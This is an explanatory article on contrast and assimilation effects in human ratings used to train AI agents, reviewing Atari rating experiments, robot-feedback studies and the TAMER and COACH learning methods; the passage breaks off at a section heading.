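# Countering contrast effects in human feedback used to train AI agents

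## What is a contrast effect, and how do human ratings train an agent?

A contrast effect occurs when someone's judgement shifts away from the quality of whatever they saw or scored just before. Average work looks worse after excellent work and better after poor work. *Yesterday’s Reward is Today’s Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists reports of the effect in synchronised swimming, student essays, court rulings, speed dating and investors' reactions to company earnings. Developers train some AI systems on scores that people give, so when a contrast effect distorts the scores, it also distorts what the system learns.

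Suppose a program plays the video game Pong moderately well, and two people each score the same recorded game from 1 to 5. One has just watched a beginner program miss almost every ball, and gives the recording a 4. The other has just watched a near-perfect program, and gives it a 2. The two-point gap comes entirely from what each person saw beforehand. These numbers are invented, but Ramesh and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with Atari games and found a shift in the same direction. The recording is the target item, which is the behaviour whose ratings researchers compare between groups that saw different things first.

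### From a score to a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game, a robot's workspace or a conversation, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well it did. The agent's policy sets how likely it is to take each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that brought high reward more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same vocabulary to chatbots, where the user's prompt is the situation and the reply is the action.

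A game's score can serve as the agent's reward. For many other tasks, nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, so raters judge what the agent did instead. A rater is a person or, where stated, an AI model. Raters give their judgements as live scores, recorded scores or pairwise choices.

With live feedback, the rater watches the agent while it learns and scores each action. The training program can use that score directly as reward, or treat it as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average. A score of +3 then means the action was three points better than the agent's average, and a more skilled agent would get a lower score for the same action. The rater has to score actions in the order the agent takes them.

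Recorded ratings are scores for stored clips or texts, so the designer can choose the order in which raters see them. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study of agents that learn from ratings, participants scored a fixed set of clips, and the researchers trained five reward models on each participant's scores. A reward model is fitted to human judgements and then supplies the reward in training by giving behaviour a numerical score, including behaviour that no person has watched. A small set of ratings can therefore guide a very long training run, and any consistent error in the ratings can affect the whole run.

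For pairwise choices, the rater sees two items and picks the better one. In *PAWS* (2026), a study of robot learning, ten people each made 50 such choices per task between side-by-side videos of a robot pressing a button or opening a door, with no option to declare a tie. To turn choices into rewards, researchers commonly assume that the chance of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

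P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%. Fitting finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. A second stage trains the policy to earn high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version.

Human feedback for language models usually takes the form of choices. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes training on relative rankings as common practice, with scores on a 1–5 scale often serving only as extra information about each item. Many public chatbots also collect a thumbs up or down on a single reply, which is a score on a two-point scale.

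### A model of a biased rating

Number the items in the order in which a rater judges them, so that item t comes right after item t − 1. A simple model splits the rating y_t into parts:

y_t = a + q_t − c(q_{t−1} − m) + e_t

The item's true quality is q_t, and the previous item's is q_{t−1}. The rater's usual level, m, is the quality the rater has come to expect. The contrast coefficient, c, is how many points the rating falls for each point that the previous item's quality was above m. Severity, a, is the rater's stable tendency to score high or low regardless of order, so a strict rater has a negative a. The remainder, e_t, is random noise.

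Suppose a rater has a = 0, m = 5 and c = 0.3, with no noise. An item of quality 5 scores 5 − 0.3 × (9 − 5) = 3.8 after a 9, but 5 − 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 6.2 after a 1. This effect can put two items in the wrong order. An item of quality 6 scores 4.8 after a 9, which is lower than the 6.2 that the item of quality 5 scores after a 1.

Assimilation is the opposite shift, towards what the rater judged or saw just before. In the model, c is negative for assimilation. With c = −0.3, the two scores swap, so the quality-5 item gets 6.2 after the 9 and 3.8 after the 1.

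Unlike a contrast effect, severity shifts both ratings equally. A strict rater with a = −1 and the same contrast coefficient would give 2.8 and 5.2, each a point lower. Drift is a slow change in a rater's standard over a session or over weeks, equivalent to letting a or m change over time. Someone who grows stricter through the afternoon rates late clips lower, whether good or bad, even if each one follows a clip of exactly average quality.

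Noise is the part of a rating that nobody could predict from the order of the items, such as an error caused by a lapse of attention or a wrong keypress. Averaging over many raters reduces noise, but it reduces contrast only if the raters saw different things beforehand. If a hundred people all watch the 9 first, their average for the next item is still 3.8.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for a different source of error, the strain raters may be under while they work. Independent variation around a stable judgement averages out as the data grow, but a persistent push in one direction can survive the averaging and enter the reward model. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, not as evidence that such a push exists in any particular dataset. They also note that the datasets open to outside analysis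 usually lack a record of what each rater had seen earlier. The same gap affects contrast, because without that record q_{t−1} is unknown and nobody can estimate c afterwards.

Researchers who can run a new study can separate order effects from noise by having people rate the same items twice. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a design in which some raters see the same sequence both times and others see a new one. Noise changes the second set of scores in both groups, so if scores change more in the group that sees a new sequence, the order caused the extra change.

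### Why people judge relatively

A 5 on a ten-point scale has no fixed meaning in the way that five kilograms has. The rater must work out what counts as a 5, and the other items are the obvious material to work with. The psychologist Allen Parducci turned this into range-frequency theory in the 1960s. On that account a judgement is a compromise between two quantities. The range value, R, is how far up an item lies between the worst and the best items in the set. The frequency value, F, is the share of the other items that it beats. The judgement is

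J = wR + (1 − w)F

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the range value.

A clip of quality 5 shown with clips of quality 1, 2, 3 and 9 is halfway between the worst and the best, so R = 0.5. It beats three of the four others, so F = 0.75. Weighting R and F equally gives a judgement of J = 0.625. If the same clip is shown with clips of quality 1, 7, 8 and 9, R is still 0.5 because the range is the same, but the clip beats only one of the four others, so F = 0.25 and J = 0.375. On a ten-point scale, the judgement drops from 6.25 to 3.75 because the other clips are better.

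Moral judgements shift in the same way. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) describes an example from Parducci in which people rated how evil it is to poison a neighbour's barking dog, with 10 meaning extremely evil. They rated the poisoning as more evil after a mild offence, stealing a hotel towel, than after the use of guns on striking workers.

One objection is that people reinterpreted the numbers without changing their view of the dog-poisoner. Vinson and colleagues answer with an experiment by Olivola and Sagara, who found a comparable shift when people chose between a risky and a safe option with human lives at stake, a task which involves no rating scale to reinterpret. The dispute matters less for training an agent than for psychology, because the agent receives the number either way.

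In range-frequency theory, a rating depends on all the items the rater has in mind. The rating model above includes only the most recent one, which is a reasonable simplification if that item affects the rating most.

### Contrast and assimilation in practice

Vinson and colleagues looked for this pattern in just over 2.2 million Yelp reviews of about 77,000 businesses, written between 2004 and 2016, and in more than four million Amazon reviews of films and television series. They put each reviewer's ratings in date order and measured how far each one was from that reviewer's average, given the rating before it.

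Ratings on both Yelp and Amazon showed a contrast effect. Each extra star on the previous review went with a drop of about 0.16 of a star on the next. On Yelp, the drop was about half as large for the review two places back and below 0.03 by seven places back. On Amazon, it faded a little faster. A one-star review also raised the next rating more than a five-star review lowered it, perhaps because most ratings are already near four stars. The effect is small, with the previous rating accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in the next.

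The evidence is also weaker than the sample size suggests. Vinson and colleagues acknowledge that a diner may choose more carefully after a terrible meal and so actually have a better one next time. Their predictor is the previous rating, which is only a stand-in for the previous meal's quality, so 0.16 is not an estimate of c. Part of the effect may also be arithmetic, because the average against which they measured each rating includes the previous one. A high previous rating raises that average and makes the next rating look low even for an unbiased reviewer. However, the slope vanished when they shuffled the order of each reviewer's ratings. They ran this check to show that the result was not driven by regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by a more ordinary one.

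Annotators sometimes notice the shift themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator scoring texts for subjectivity reported giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is one person's impression, but the task is similar to the text rating that AI developers commission.

Contrast is far from universal, though. Even with simple stimuli such as tones and lines, the direction of the effect depends on what people are asked. Vinson and colleagues summarise decades of laboratory work in which people's estimates of a magnitude lean towards the previous item, while their category labels (small, medium, large) lean away from it. A five-point rating looks more like a category label than an estimate, so they expected contrast in the reviews.

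Exam marking showed the opposite effect, assimilation, in which scores move towards the ones before them. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analysed 67,500 English essays from a Chinese university entrance examination. A computer had distributed the essays at random among 88 experienced raters, who scored them out of 20. An essay that came after nine high scores received about 1.8 points more than an equivalent essay after none. Nine in a row is rare, and the more common difference, between essays after four high scores and essays after one, was about 0.6 points. The effect varied widely between raters, and seven of the 88 showed no detectable effect. Some of this could be drift, since a rater who is generous for an hour also produces runs of high scores. Earlier experiments, mostly with untrained raters and few essays, had found contrast. Zhao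 and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when the items resemble one another, when the judges are confident, and when they are too tired or hurried to compare.

A rater's beliefs about the items can be enough to switch the effect between contrast and assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, a study of face ratings, cites an experiment in which gymnastics judges showed assimilation when they thought successive gymnasts shared a nationality and contrast when they thought the nationalities differed. By analogy, raters might show assimilation when they think two clips show the same agent on different days, and contrast when they think the clips show rival agents. The sign of c therefore has to be measured for each task, group of raters and set of instructions.

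Contrast and assimilation, the pull towards the previous rating, can also both affect a single rating. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) had 25 students rate faces from 1 to 8, and used other people's average ratings to measure each face's attractiveness. They used a regression from the 1970s to separate the effect of the previous face from the effect of the rating the student had given it. A rating fell by 0.23 points for each extra point of the previous face's attractiveness, and rose by 0.21 for each extra point of the previous rating. When faces alternated with ringtones, the contrast with the previous item disappeared but the pull towards the previous rating remained. This fits their view that contrast arises in perception, and assimilation from anchoring on one's own last answer.

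The two effects nearly cancel. A face one point more attractive received a rating about 1.09 points higher, and that higher rating then raised the next one by about 0.23 points, about as much as the contrast lowered it. In the rating model, c is the net effect, so it would be close to zero for these students.

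## Do people rate learning agents by contrast with what they saw before?

Long before 2020, researchers who trained agents on human feedback had noticed that people's rewards changed as the agent improved. In one early system that Ramesh and colleagues mention, users gave exponentially less reward as the agent got better. Those users may have grown tired, changed their minds about what they wanted, or compared the agent with its own past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had already found signs of such comparison with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). To test whether comparison alone shifts ratings, Ramesh and colleagues showed people a bad, middling or excellent agent, chosen at random, before they rated a middling one.

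### The Atari experiments

They ran six randomised trials on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They recruited 150 adults in the United States for each trial, 900 in all, and nobody could take part twice. Three trials each used a different Atari game: Pong, Breakout (knocking out bricks with a ball) and Beam Rider (a shooting game). The other three were variants of the Pong trial.

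Each video showed an agent playing one full game. The researchers recorded the agents at different points in their training. The low agent earned about 10% of the best score that a state-of-the-art agent of the same type could reach, the moderate agent 40–60%, and the high agent 100%. Each level had two recordings so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single video. The researchers hid the game score in all but one variant, because people who train agents on real tasks often have no score to consult.

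Each participant watched and rated one video, then watched and rated another. The low group saw the low agent first, the high group saw the high agent first, and both then rated the moderate agent, the target. The control group saw the moderate agent twice. The scale ran from 1 (terrible) through 3 (average) to 5 (excellent), and participants had no guidance on what sort of play deserved each score.

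Before watching the videos, participants answered two questions about the task and the game, and the researchers dropped everyone who got them wrong. That left 658 of the 900 participants, with 31 to 41 in each group instead of 50. Because of this order, the videos could not have affected who passed. This matters because losing so many people can be a serious problem if the groups lose different kinds of people.

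The researchers then checked that people saw the agents as intended. The average ratings of the first video were:

| Game | Low agent | Moderate agent | High agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.94 | 2.63 | 4.50 |
| Beam Rider | 2.12 | 3.03 | 3.68 |
| Breakout | 1.16 | 4.06 | 4.50 |

All the differences within each game were statistically significant, but they varied in size. In Pong, people rated the moderate agent much closer to the low agent than to the high one. In Breakout, they rated it much closer to the high agent, less than half a point below.

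The target ratings showed a contrast effect in all three games. People who had just watched the low agent rated the target higher than the control group did, and people who had just watched the high agent rated it lower. All six comparisons had p values below 0.01, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 1% of the time if the first video had no effect.

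A p value does not show how big an effect is, and the paper plots the average target ratings without printing them. For all six trials, the table gives another measure, calculated from the published test statistics. It compares a person picked at random from the low group with one from the control group, and shows how often each gave the target the higher rating, counting a tie as half a win. If the first video had no effect, each share would be 50%.

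| Trial | People (low, control, high) | Low-group rater above control rater | High-group rater below control rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32, 38, 34 | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 41, 34, 40 | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 31, 36, 32 | 69% | 64% |
| Pong, score visible | 41, 37, 35 | 73% | 55% |
| Pong, target from 60% of training | 38, 40, 34 | 63% | 64% |
| Pong, target from 80% of training | 39, 39, 37 | 56% | 55% |

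A share of about two-thirds is a sizeable effect, much larger than the one Vinson and colleagues found in online reviews. The effect is this large partly because the first videos were extreme. A rater who watches an agent train will rarely see near-perfect play followed immediately by mediocre play.

Participants rated the first video as well as watching it, so the shares measure the net effect of contrast with that video and the pull towards its rating. This pull nearly cancelled the contrast in Huang and colleagues' face ratings, but it was not strong enough to do so here.

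### The control group's position

Ramesh and colleagues treated the control group's rating of its first video as "ground truth" for the target. The low and high groups rated the target second, so their ratings differ from the control group's in position as well as in what came before.

Suppose people add 0.2 points (an invented figure) to whatever they rate second, perhaps because they have relaxed into the task. Both groups' target ratings would then be 0.2 points too high for reasons unrelated to contrast. This shift could not have produced the results by itself, because it would move both groups in the same direction and they moved in opposite directions. But it could make the low group's effect look bigger than it is and the high group's look smaller.

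Comparing the low group directly with the high group avoids this problem, since both rated the target second. The paper reports this test only for the trial with a visible score, where the low group's ratings were clearly higher (p < 0.0001). In the three main trials, we can infer indirectly that the low group also rated the target higher, because its ratings were above the control group's and the high group's were below. This is good evidence that the first video changed the ratings, but weaker evidence of how much of the effect was overrating after a bad agent and how much was underrating after a good one. The control group's second ratings would have been a better baseline for measuring that split, because the low and high groups also rated the target second.

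### When the score is visible

Ramesh and colleagues repeated the Pong trial with the same videos but left the score on screen, to test whether giving raters something objective to judge by would reduce the effect. The low group still overrated the target compared with the control group (p < 0.0001). The high group underrated it less than before, and the difference from the control group was no longer significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.069).

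A general tendency to rate the second video higher would produce the same lopsided pattern, so the pattern does not show that seeing the score keeps raters from being too harsh but not from being too lenient. Comparing the low and high groups avoids this problem, and the effect there was large. In about 78% of pairs, the person from the low group gave a higher rating than the person from the high group. People still rated by contrast when they could plainly see the score. The paper does not report the same comparison for the trial with the score hidden, so it is hard to say whether seeing the score helped a little.

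### When the target is a better player

The two remaining variants changed the target, using agents recorded 60% and 80% of the way through training instead of the 40% used in the main Pong trial. The contrast effect was significant at 40% and 60%. At 80%, an overall test found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.24).

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that by 80% of training, the target had become almost indistinguishable from the high agent, which left little contrast between them. This may be true for the high group, although in Breakout people rated the moderate and high agents only 0.44 points apart and the effect still appeared. It does not explain the result for the low group, which had just watched an agent far worse than the target. The maximum rating of 5 might have limited how much higher that group could rate the target, but the moderate agent in Breakout already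 averaged 4.06 and the low group there still rated it higher.

The trial may simply have been too small. With 39 people in each group, the 56% in the table has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be the 66% found in the main Pong trial. Ramesh and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say the null result could be due to either the absence of an effect or the way they measured it. The result is not good evidence that contrast effects disappear once an agent plays well.

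Some of the paper's p values also don't match the test statistics printed beside them. For the high group in Beam Rider, the paper reports p < 0.0001, but the statistic and group sizes imply a value between about 0.01 and 0.05. The paper reports p values of 0.054 and 0.063 for the separate comparisons with the control group at 80% of training, and 0.069 for the high group with a visible score. These look like near misses, but the statistics imply that all three should be well above 0.1. The mismatches don't undermine the main result, which rests on the same pattern in three games, but the evidence for the weak results is probably weaker than the reported p values suggest.

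### One earlier video is not a training session

Each participant saw only one video before the target. Someone training an agent may watch it play hundreds of games as it improves slowly and unevenly, and it is unclear how the contrast effect would develop over that time.

The contrast effect could fade as a rater watches more videos. A rater watching a second video has almost nothing but the first to compare it with, but after two hundred the rater has a settled idea of average play, which one brilliant game may not change much. The effect could also build up if the rater's standard rises as the agent improves, so that the same mediocre play gets a lower rating each week. The simulated trainers in the same paper grow stricter in this way as the agent's best score rises, but the human trials did not test this assumption.

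The participants also rated whole games, whereas people who give live feedback often score single actions a few seconds apart. These trials don't show whether a clever move makes the next ordinary one look worse. The participants were rating recordings, and no agent was learning from them.

### What has followed with robots

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the Atari trials with games, robots or language models. Several related studies with robots provide suggestive evidence.

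Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, came closest to studying a long session. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab and redirect the arm at any time. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed, if left uncorrected, in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Failures in both groups came from the same mix of wrong holes and missed targets, so people saw the same kinds of mistake whether the robot's record was good or bad.

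People were more sensitive to poor behaviour from the competent robot, at least when its movements did not disguise where it was going. They were also more likely to correct the competent robot unnecessarily and to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent one. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and let its mistakes pass.

A contrast effect would produce a difference in this direction, because people would hold the robot that had been doing well to a stricter standard. But people were correcting the robots, not rating them, and corrections take physical effort. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts and the competent one in only 16, so people may have got tired of pushing the arm. Tiredness explains the withheld corrections better than the unnecessary ones.

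A much smaller study found an order effect by accident. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested whether people judge a cute robot more leniently by having 14 people give feedback to the same machine with a cute face and with a plain one. People rated the cute face 4.29 out of 5 for cuteness if they saw it second and 3.71 if they saw it first. They rated the plain face 2.43 if they saw it second and 3.14 if they saw it first. Seeing one face first seems to have made the other look more extreme, and Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline.

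About seven people saw the faces in each order, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Another limitation is that the scores concern looks. Participants' overall opinion of the robot was lower for whichever version came second (3.35, against 3.86 for the first), which suggests that position can matter on its own.

Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), collected data that could test for contrast, though they used it for something else. Thirty-six people scored a robot from 1 to 10 on each attempt at Set, a card game in which players find three cards that fit together according to certain rules. The robot kept trying until it found the answer. A formula that used only the number of right cards in the current attempt and the number of rules that attempt satisfied explained an average of 84% of the variation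 in each person's scores.

The previous attempt could still affect scores despite that 84%. Much of the 84% comes from the easy distinction between successes and failures, since people gave successes almost exactly 10 and failures about 4 on average. In most of the sequences, the robot also improved one step at a time, so the previous attempt was nearly always slightly worse than the current one. A contrast effect would then raise most scores by a similar amount, and the formula would fit those higher scores without revealing the effect.

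The robot's scripted attempts include a more useful comparison. On three of the boards, its second attempt had one correct card and satisfied two rules. The first attempt was clearly worse on one of these boards, with no correct cards and one rule satisfied, and about as good as the second on the other two. If people rate by contrast, they should rate the second attempt higher on the board where the first was clearly worse than on the other two. This test would be imperfect because the cards differed between boards, but it would need no new participants.

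Other robot studies show that feedback changes over time without showing why. Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, filmed 72 people playing Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot. People's faces moved less when the robot came to help in the last two games than in the middle two. Fading novelty would explain this as well as contrast would, and the result concerns facial expressions rather than scores. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, found that many people changed their scores when they rated the same robot clips a second time. The clips were in the same order both times, so a change in order cannot be the reason.

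Researchers who collect feedback now treat earlier items as a possible source of bias. The survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the size of a score may depend on the scores before it, and recommends treating a sequence of feedback as connected when measuring this bias. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), participants rated a mobile robot's competence in 20 videos, which the researchers shuffled to reduce order effects. Shuffling the videos does not show how large those effects would have been.

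### Chatbots and other text

Nobody appears to have tested whether raters judge the same language model reply differently after seeing a much better one than after seeing a much worse one. Discussions of the risk draw on psychology instead. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists primacy and recency effects (the extra influence of the first or latest thing a person sees) among the biases that could affect raters.

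*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* cites reports of order effects in people's ratings of the emotional intensity of texts, the sentiment of product reviews, and hate speech. These reports make it plausible that order also affects ratings of chatbot replies, but an order effect can shift ratings away from earlier items (contrast) or toward them (assimilation).

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found assimilation in chatbot ratings, but to a number rather than to a previous reply. Some participants saw a numerical anchor of 100 before rating. Among those who had rated conversational replies before, the average rating was about 74 with the anchor and 38 without it. People new to the task showed no such gap. When the researchers changed how they collected the ratings, the difference between experienced and new raters reversed,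 so even this effect was unreliable.

People who rate language models are inconsistent enough that contrast could be part of the cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines how consistently people judge whether content is harmful. In small samples, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. But random noise would also produce inconsistency, and we can't distinguish contrast from noise by the total amount alone.

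Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk face the same difficulty with their hypothesis about raters' emotional states. Language models may respond differently to distressing prompts for many reasons, including their design and later safety training, so a pattern in the finished models cannot show what happened to the raters. They argue that establishing a cause requires direct evidence from raters or a controlled experiment that separates the effect of exposure from changes in the task. The Atari trials separated the two for game-playing agents by randomising the first video.

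## When is a relative rating an error, and when is it what the learner needs?

Good animal trainers reward improvement. A trainer might praise a dog for coming halfway when called and, once the dog does that every time, hold back praise until it comes all the way. The trainer has made no mistake, although in a list of scores the lower reward for the same behaviour would look like a contrast effect.

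*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al.) describes three strategies that trainers learn from behaviour analysis. Trainers praise a good action less as it becomes routine, give more feedback for a big change in behaviour than for a small one, and praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but criticise it once the learner can do better. If people rate AI agents this way, correcting their scores for contrast could remove useful information.

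### The virtual dog

To see whether people do this, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs avoided them by the shortest route. Before training began, participants saw examples of each behaviour and learned which kind of dog they had.

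The dog then made three trips, and participants scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels along the slider ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The first two trips were bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. The last trip was alright for everyone, whatever feedback they had given. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that trip:

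| Dog's first two trips | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people whose dog had been bad praised the same step that everyone else criticized. Their feedback differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups. The evidence that their feedback was positive is weaker, because the researchers used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.09.

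The scores don't follow a simple contrast pattern. The group with the good dog gave higher scores on average than the group with the alright dog, though the difference wasn't significant. If better earlier behaviour had made people rate more harshly, the group with the good dog would have given the lowest scores.

The same result is hard to explain if people score improvement. An alright dog that stays alright should then score about zero, but it scored −18.3. Those participants had already scored the same detour twice, and the researchers had fixed the dog's route in advance, so it ignored their feedback. Perhaps they were punishing it for not listening, while a detour by a good dog looked like a one-off slip.

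People were also told how well trained their dog was, and someone who hears that a dog is bad may expect little of it and rate it generously, even without comparing the third trip with the first two. So the experiment shows that people's view of the learner can change their feedback from criticism to praise, but not whether they were teaching deliberately or rating by contrast without noticing.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* supports part of the teaching interpretation. In two experiments with a virtual animal, people's feedback looked more like comments on the animal's actions than like a reward for it to maximise. This doesn't show that the feedback was relative to past behaviour, because a comment such as "that was right" needs no comparison with the past.

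### The advantage function

The advantage, which measures an action against the agent's current policy, gives improvement an exact meaning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if the policy chooses the first action too. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values in s, weighted by how often the agent picks each action.

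Suppose that walking through the green is worth 2 to the dog, the detour 5 and the short route 9. These values stay fixed as the dog learns. Early on, it walks through the green 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time, so V = 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.5. Later, it takes the short route 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, so V = 8.45.

| Action | Q | Advantage early | Advantage later |
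|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green | 2 | −0.5 | −6.45 |
| Detour | 5 | +2.5 | −3.45 |
| Short route | 9 | +6.5 | +0.55 |

A trainer who scored by advantage would praise the detour at first and criticise it later, although the detour had not changed. Praise for the short route would shrink towards zero as that route became routine. All three of the trainers' strategies follow from the advantage formula.

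### COACH: the score as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. Many reinforcement learning programs include a critic, a component that estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's score instead. Its basic update is

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

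Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, α is the step size and f is the trainer's score. The last term is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent just took. A positive score makes that action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version for neural networks in which the score can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it sets the direction of the change but not its size.

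The trainer doesn't have to know V exactly, because subtracting any amount that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update the same. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between two actions worth 2 and 6. A trainer who has just watched an expert takes 10 points off both, giving −8 and −4. The trainer now punishes both actions, but the worse one twice as hard. Making one action less likely makes the other more likely, so on average the agent shifts towards the better action just as fast as it would with scores of 2 and 6.

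This tolerance has limits. Individual updates become noisier, which matters when a person gives only a few dozen scores. And if the trainer can only give −1, 0 or 1, harshness makes both actions' scores −1, so the difference between the actions is lost and the average update is zero.

### TAMER: the score as a lasting standard

TAMER, an older method, fits a model that predicts the trainer's score for each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest prediction (Knox and Stone, 2014, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*). It ignores later rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the consequences into account. This suits feedback that depends on the quality of the action and not on what the agent usually does, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls policy-independent feedback.

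Scores for improvement can mislead such a model. Suppose the dog tried the detour only early in training and the short route only later. In the table above, the detour scores +2.5 and the short route +0.55, so TAMER would choose the detour. The trainer scored each route correctly at the time, but against different baselines.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a failure of this kind on a real robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder and to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession for staying. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the score TAMER had learned to expect for staying, so the predicted score for staying fell below the one for moving. With COACH, any positive score strengthens the action it follows.

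They also compared learning methods in a simulated grid world with three kinds of artificial trainer, running each combination of method and trainer 99 times. One of the methods, Q-learning, is a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward and maximises the long-run total.

| What the trainer scored | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward (reaching the goal, avoiding bad squares) | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor, but reasonable once scores could also affect earlier actions |
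| Whether each action was correct | Poor | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement, measured by the advantage | Slow, and 14% of runs were still doing badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never reached the goal | Best |

Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH's win in the last row is unsurprising because the artificial trainer calculated the exact advantage from the agent's policy. A human trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent. The robot tests are even weaker evidence because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports.

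Researchers disagree about how badly TAMER copes with a moving standard. Knox and Stone expected trainers' standards to change and suggested giving recent scores more weight. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, give an argument in TAMER's favour: the best action always has the highest advantage, so a model that kept up with the changes would still choose correctly. In their grid-world test, TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback, though they note that it did well in other experiments.

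To keep up, the learner needs new scores for every action. The robot's trainer had just rescored staying but not moving forward, so the prediction for moving forward was out of date. Giving more weight to the newest score would only have made the prediction for staying fall faster.

Shah and colleagues point out that COACH ignores the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In one example, going left is worth about 14 to a patient agent and going right about 10, while for an impatient agent left is worth about 4 and right about 10. COACH always behaves as if the agent were patient. Shah and colleagues proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges whether the feedback is task rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages, although it may settle on a policy that is only locally best. The proofs assume that the trainer gives only one kind of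 feedback, which real people may not do.

### A test that separates teaching from bias

A learner can find out whether it is improving from a comparison with its own past performance, but not from a comparison with an unrelated agent. If a learner usually plays at level 4 and now plays at level 5, it has improved, whether or not the rater has just watched an expert.

In the Atari rating experiments, no agent was learning from the scores, and participants were asked to rate how good the play was. As ratings of quality, the shifted scores were errors. But some participants may have thought the two videos showed the same agent before and after practice, and given it credit for progress.

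An experiment could test whether raters are teaching or rating by contrast. All raters would watch the same weak clip before the same target clip. The researchers would tell half of them that both clips show one learner at different times, and the other half that they show two unrelated agents. Everyone would see a short summary of the target agent's usual play, then score how much the agent improved on it in the target clip. If raters are teaching, the weak clip should raise the score only when they think it shows the same learner. If it raises the score equally in both groups, they are rating by contrast.

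Comparing a learner with its own past can still go wrong if the trainer looks only at the previous game. Suppose an agent that usually plays at level 5 has a lucky game at level 9 and then plays at level 6. The level 6 game is an improvement on the agent's usual play, but a trainer who compares it with the lucky game will punish the agent for it.

People also need to see the right examples of an agent's behavior to judge its progress. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants judged whether an update had improved an agent's policy. Those who saw demonstrations chosen to highlight important differences were the most accurate about the whole policy. Those who saw the agent on the game board they had given feedback on were the most accurate about that board, but less accurate about the whole policy. A rater who keeps watching one situation may therefore mistake a local improvement for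 a general one.

### Choosing what raters should report

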